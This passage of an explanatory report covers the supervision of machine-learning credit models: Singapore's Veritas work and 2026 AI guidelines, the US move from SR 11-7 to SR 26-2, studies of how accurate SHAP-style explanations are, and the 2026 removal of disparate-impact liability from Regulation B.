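The consortium, which by then had 27 members, published five white papers in February 2022. The Monetary Authority of Singapore credited Standard Chartered, HSBC and TruEra with developing the transparency methodology and applying it to credit risk scoring and customer marketing. The methodology helps a firm decide whether a model's predictions need explaining to its own staff or to outsiders, and in how much depth. Veritas Document 3C sets out the method, and Document 4 contains the case studies. In its announcement, the authority gave no findings from the credit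 case and did not say whether that case involved the model from the 2020 pilot. Other firms again handled the fairness work, with Swiss Re and Accenture refining that methodology and applying it to insurance.

The consortium also released free software, whose first version covered only fairness. Version 2.0 added transparency, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*, and seven financial institutions tried to build the Veritas methods into their own governance. The Edge Singapore reported that Standard Chartered and HSBC were among the seven.

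### Singapore's rules in 2026

Singapore has since moved from principles to more detailed supervisory expectations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, including boosted-tree credit models and chatbots. Firms may tailor their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

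The guidelines' parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and capability follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The later date probably matters more for the kind of work TruEra did, since a model's life cycle includes its testing and monitoring. Twenty-four banks, insurers and other companies have developed a toolkit with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026) that firms can already use for both traditional AI and newer systems.

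The guidelines also hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys its credit model from a supplier will still be responsible for how the model treats applicants.

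## Datta's argument about SR 11-7, and the guidance that replaced it

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that Datta had asked them five years earlier to clarify for machine learning. The new guidance was shorter, while Singapore was making its expectations for AI more detailed.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in April 2011 together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), states that a model can do harm if it contains errors or if a bank misuses it. The regulators' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the bank to act on them. These were generally staff who had not built the model,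 did not use it and had no stake in its approval.

Validation had three core parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examined the model's design and the evidence for its methods and inputs. In ongoing monitoring, they checked that the model still worked as products, clients and markets changed. In outcomes analysis, they compared predictions with what had happened, for example in a period whose data the developers had not used to build the model. The regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate purchased models as well as their own.

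Outcomes analysis works the same way for a scorecard and a boosted-tree model, since it needs only predictions and repayment records. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess for a boosted-tree model, because it has no weights for a validator to check.

### What Datta asked for

In January 2021, when the Federal Reserve was considering a request for public comment on AI in finance, Datta wrote about SR 11-7 in an article for insideHPC. He called it "a well thought out framework" and did not propose replacing it, but he was concerned about how to apply it to complex models. Validators had to work out how to test whether such a model was robust, find its blind spots, assess its conceptual soundness and notice when it began to deteriorate. Researchers had developed methods for this, and some were already in software products. But it was still unclear how banks should interpret SR 11-7 for machine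 learning, so he wanted the Federal Reserve and the OCC to tell them.

He also asked for clearer rules on the reasons and advice lenders owed refused applicants, and on how accurate these had to be. On fairness, he asked how lenders should measure gaps between groups, trace them to particular inputs or flaws in the training data, and reduce them.

Datta was TruEra's president, and QII was the first method he cited. Clearer rules would probably have helped the company sell its software, but the uncertainty was real. In *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, FinRegLab, which sells no such product, later drew up a similar list of topics for regulators, including the qualities that lenders should look for in an explanation method.

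Datta had set out stricter standards for explanations a few months earlier, in comments to the US standards body NIST on its draft principles for explainable AI. In *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) wrote that explanations should distinguish the inputs that drive a prediction from those that merely vary with them. They cited SR 11-7 to support making stability a core part of trust in AI. They also argued that a person who has the explanation should be able to reach the model's decision independently. A short list of reasons for refusing a loan would fail this test, because it does not show how close the applicant came to approval.

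### From explanation to validation

Datta's argument assumes that explaining a model helps to validate it. How much an explanation helps in assessing conceptual soundness depends partly on how that term is defined. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how far a model relies on inputs that suit its intended task. An explanation tool can supply much of the evidence for that, because it shows which inputs the model uses. SR 11-7's broader definition also covered the model's construction, its documentation and the judgments behind its design. An influence score cannot show whether the developers chose a sensible definition of default or left out the borrowers they knew least about.

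The TruLens demonstration used deep neural networks rather than credit models. The researchers proposed that a conceptually sound model must also withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, and they compared explanations of networks trained with and without this goal. Their own work therefore combined explanation with a separate test of the model's behaviour.

Explanations can also help with monitoring. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a shift in the reasons a lender gives for refusals may be a sign that its applicants have changed or that the model is behaving differently. Explanations are least useful for outcomes analysis, where validators need to know who repaid. Wherever validators do rely on an explanation, they need it to be accurate.

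### How accurate are the explanations?

FinRegLab tested this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. They built a range of credit models and applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) along with several free tools. TruEra was not among the seven. Since nobody knew the true explanations, the team compared the tools' outputs with each other and with objective benchmarks. It published its results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023.

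Some tools reliably found the inputs that mattered for refusal notices, fair-lending analysis and risk management, even in complex models. No tool was best at every task. FinRegLab later added that many of the tools based on SHAP, the free method that uses Shapley values, had performed well. This result is encouraging for QII, which also uses Shapley values, but it is not a test of TruEra's software. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share a method, because they may share its errors.

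In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, the Bank of Spain economists Alonso and Carbó (2022) avoided this problem by generating 250 synthetic datasets that resembled credit records, with 45 to 100 inputs each and default rates of 3% to 7%. To create a known true ranking of the inputs, they made some less informative than others by adding noise, deleting values, moving values between borrowers, or making defaulters and other borrowers look more alike.

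They then trained a boosted-tree model and a neural network on each dataset and explained both in two ways. One was SHAP. The other was permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among borrowers and measures how much worse the model predicts. To compare each resulting ranking with the true one, they used a score that gives more weight to the top of the list:

score = (1 − ρ) × [A(1) + ρA(2) + ρ²A(3) + …]

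A(d) is the share of the top d inputs that the two rankings have in common, and a smaller ρ puts more weight on the first few. Identical rankings score 1. The average scores were:

| Model and focus | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, whole ranking (ρ = 0.99) | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| Boosted trees, top inputs (ρ = 0.925) | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network, whole ranking (ρ = 0.99) | 0.840 | 0.836 |
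| Neural network, top inputs (ρ = 0.925) | 0.558 | 0.555 |

SHAP did better on boosted trees, but the difference for neural networks was not statistically significant. The scores for the top inputs are more informative than those for the whole ranking, where even a random order would score well above zero because both lists contain the same inputs. The top-input scores also varied widely across the datasets, from 0.337 to 0.867 for SHAP on boosted trees. In one example, SHAP ranked the most important input first but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th.

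These scores depend on how well the model learned the data as well as on how accurately the explanations describe the model. Alonso and Carbó compared the explanations with the data, while a validator wants to know what the model does. If a model has failed to learn that an input matters, an accurate explanation will rank that input low and score lower as a result. This may partly explain why explanations of better-predicting models scored higher. On the other hand, the inputs in the invented data were almost uncorrelated, which makes the task easier than it would be with real credit records, and the economists left correlated inputs to later research.

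FinRegLab's more recent framework, from April 2026, draws on discussions with large banks. It is a guide to practice rather than a new test, and it relies on the Stanford study and other earlier research for evidence of the tools' accuracy. It reports that practitioners have rejected one early method, in which a lender fitted a linear model to imitate the complex one and then explained the linear model. Lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values instead. Even good tools give somewhat different explanations depending on the data sample and the comparison group.

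### Two alternatives to explaining a complex model

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) put less weight on explanation and want regulators to make validation central, which means testing whether a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They argue that poor explanations can make people believe they understand a faulty model and lead them to trust it. A system that has passed rigorous tests may deserve more trust than one that only comes with a plausible explanation. They still want developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable.

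Lending is a difficult case for this view because a US lender has to give reasons for a refusal however well its model predicts. Outcomes also take months or years, and the lender never sees them for applicants it refused. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves describe a credit model that penalises certain groups, where nobody can find the source of the bias without an explanation. Their position is closer to Datta's than their title suggests, since he also treated explanation as a means of testing models. They are right that a validator needs more than explanations to validate a model.

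The other alternative is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, argue that tools such as SHAP and LIME give approximations, which may not explain the model accurately. Sudjianto works at H2O.ai, one of the vendors in FinRegLab's trials, and Zhang at Wells Fargo. They recommend limiting a model's form instead, for example to:

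f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here g₀ is the average prediction, each gⱼ is the effect of one input, and each gⱼₖ is the extra effect of a pair of inputs. The effects can be curves, so the model can fit more patterns than a scorecard can, and a validator can plot every effect.

This form shows the difference between the two lenders in the earlier example, whose models had identical Shapley values. The first lender approves only applicants with high income and low debt. For someone with low income and high debt, its model starts at 1/4, subtracts 1/4 for income and 1/4 for debt, and adds a pair effect of 1/4, which gives 0. The second lender's model also starts at 1/4 but subtracts 1/8 for each input and has no pair effect. Shapley values don't show this difference because they divide the pair effect between the two inputs.

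Datta and his co-authors had disputed the case for readable models in their comments to NIST. They wrote that more complex models often perform better and may capture details that make them more robust. They also denied that models with joint effects for pairs of inputs are fully readable, since people find plots of those effects hard to interpret. A model with 140 inputs, like Standard Chartered's, has 9,730 possible pairs, too many for people to read, so its developers would have to restrict it to a few.

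A bank can settle much of this dispute for its own loans by building both kinds of model and comparing them. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend doing this and choosing the readable model if it performs about as well. This is sound advice because a readable model doesn't need a separate explanation, which could be wrong. Datta's objection matters when the readable model predicts noticeably worse.

### What SR 26-2 changed

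On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. The main addition relevant to Datta's argument concerns conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the model.

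The revised guidance partly meets Datta's request about model risk. The regulators accept that a validator may use explanation tools as evidence of conceptual soundness. They also confirm that the principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which includes boosted-tree credit models. They do not name suitable measures or say how accurate these must be, and a bank could instead compare the model with others and use no explanation tool. The regulators attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and there appears to be no public evidence that Datta's article influenced it.

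Datta had also hoped that clearer expectations would set uniform standards, but SR 26-2 leaves more to each bank. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). SR 26-2 also drops the yearly review of every model.

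Orrick also found less emphasis on separating validators from developers. That separation matters for explanations because developers have a stake in the result, and the choice of tool and comparison group can change it. The explanation tool may itself count as a model under SR 26-2, since it uses statistical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. If so, a bank that relies on it for important decisions should validate it too.

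The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It is unclear whether they have. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. A separate OCC framework (2026) covers how examiners should evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions.

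Banks below the threshold may still have to answer questions about their models. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by June regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

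### Reasons for refusal

Consumer law, not SR 26-2, governs what lenders must tell refused applicants. Lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and the reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors they considered. They need not explain how or why a factor mattered. Regulators discourage listing more than four or five reasons, so errors near the top of a ranking of inputs are especially serious. A method that ranks the second most important input tenth would leave it off the notice.

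Datta was therefore right to stress accuracy, and regulators have partly addressed it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a 2022 circular that lenders could not excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming their algorithm was too opaque. Sudjianto and Zhang add that lenders had to ensure the accuracy of explanations produced after the fact. But according to FinRegLab, the rules set no measure or threshold for accuracy, so lenders still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

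Datta overstated the law in treating advice to applicants as compulsory, because the word "actionability" does not appear in federal guidance. Lenders must disclose even reasons the applicant can do nothing about except wait, such as a past bankruptcy. Some lenders choose to write more helpful notices. For example, if a model penalises both very few and very many credit accounts, a lender may write "too few" or "too many" credit accounts, because an applicant would learn little from "number of credit accounts".

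### Fair lending

FinRegLab's trials provided some of the evidence on fairness that Datta had asked for. The traditional approach of adjusting a small set of inputs made models much less accurate and little or no fairer. Automated methods that search across many versions of a model produced fairer and more accurate models than this approach did. A bank that searches for hidden bias and responds by removing a few proxies may therefore gain little.

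Datta, Sen and Gopinath told NIST that measuring disparate impact should be a precondition for adopting any AI. Regulators have since moved away from this kind of testing. For decades, a lending practice could break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because of its disparate impact, meaning its discriminatory effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. On 22 April 2026, five days after SR 26-2, the CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which implements the act, and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July.

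In the earlier example, a lender's reliance on continuous employment produced a 30-percentage-point gap between men and women. Under the revised rule, that gap alone no longer breaches Regulation B. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. A bank may still want to know what causes a gap, but it has less legal reason to find out.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations, including SolasAI, whose tools FinRegLab had tested, sued the CFPB on 27 May. The Alliance argues that the change increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms. The plaintiffs contend that the act itself permits disparate-impact claims, so the CFPB had no authority to eliminate them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and lenders are subject to the revised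 rule unless the court sets it aside.
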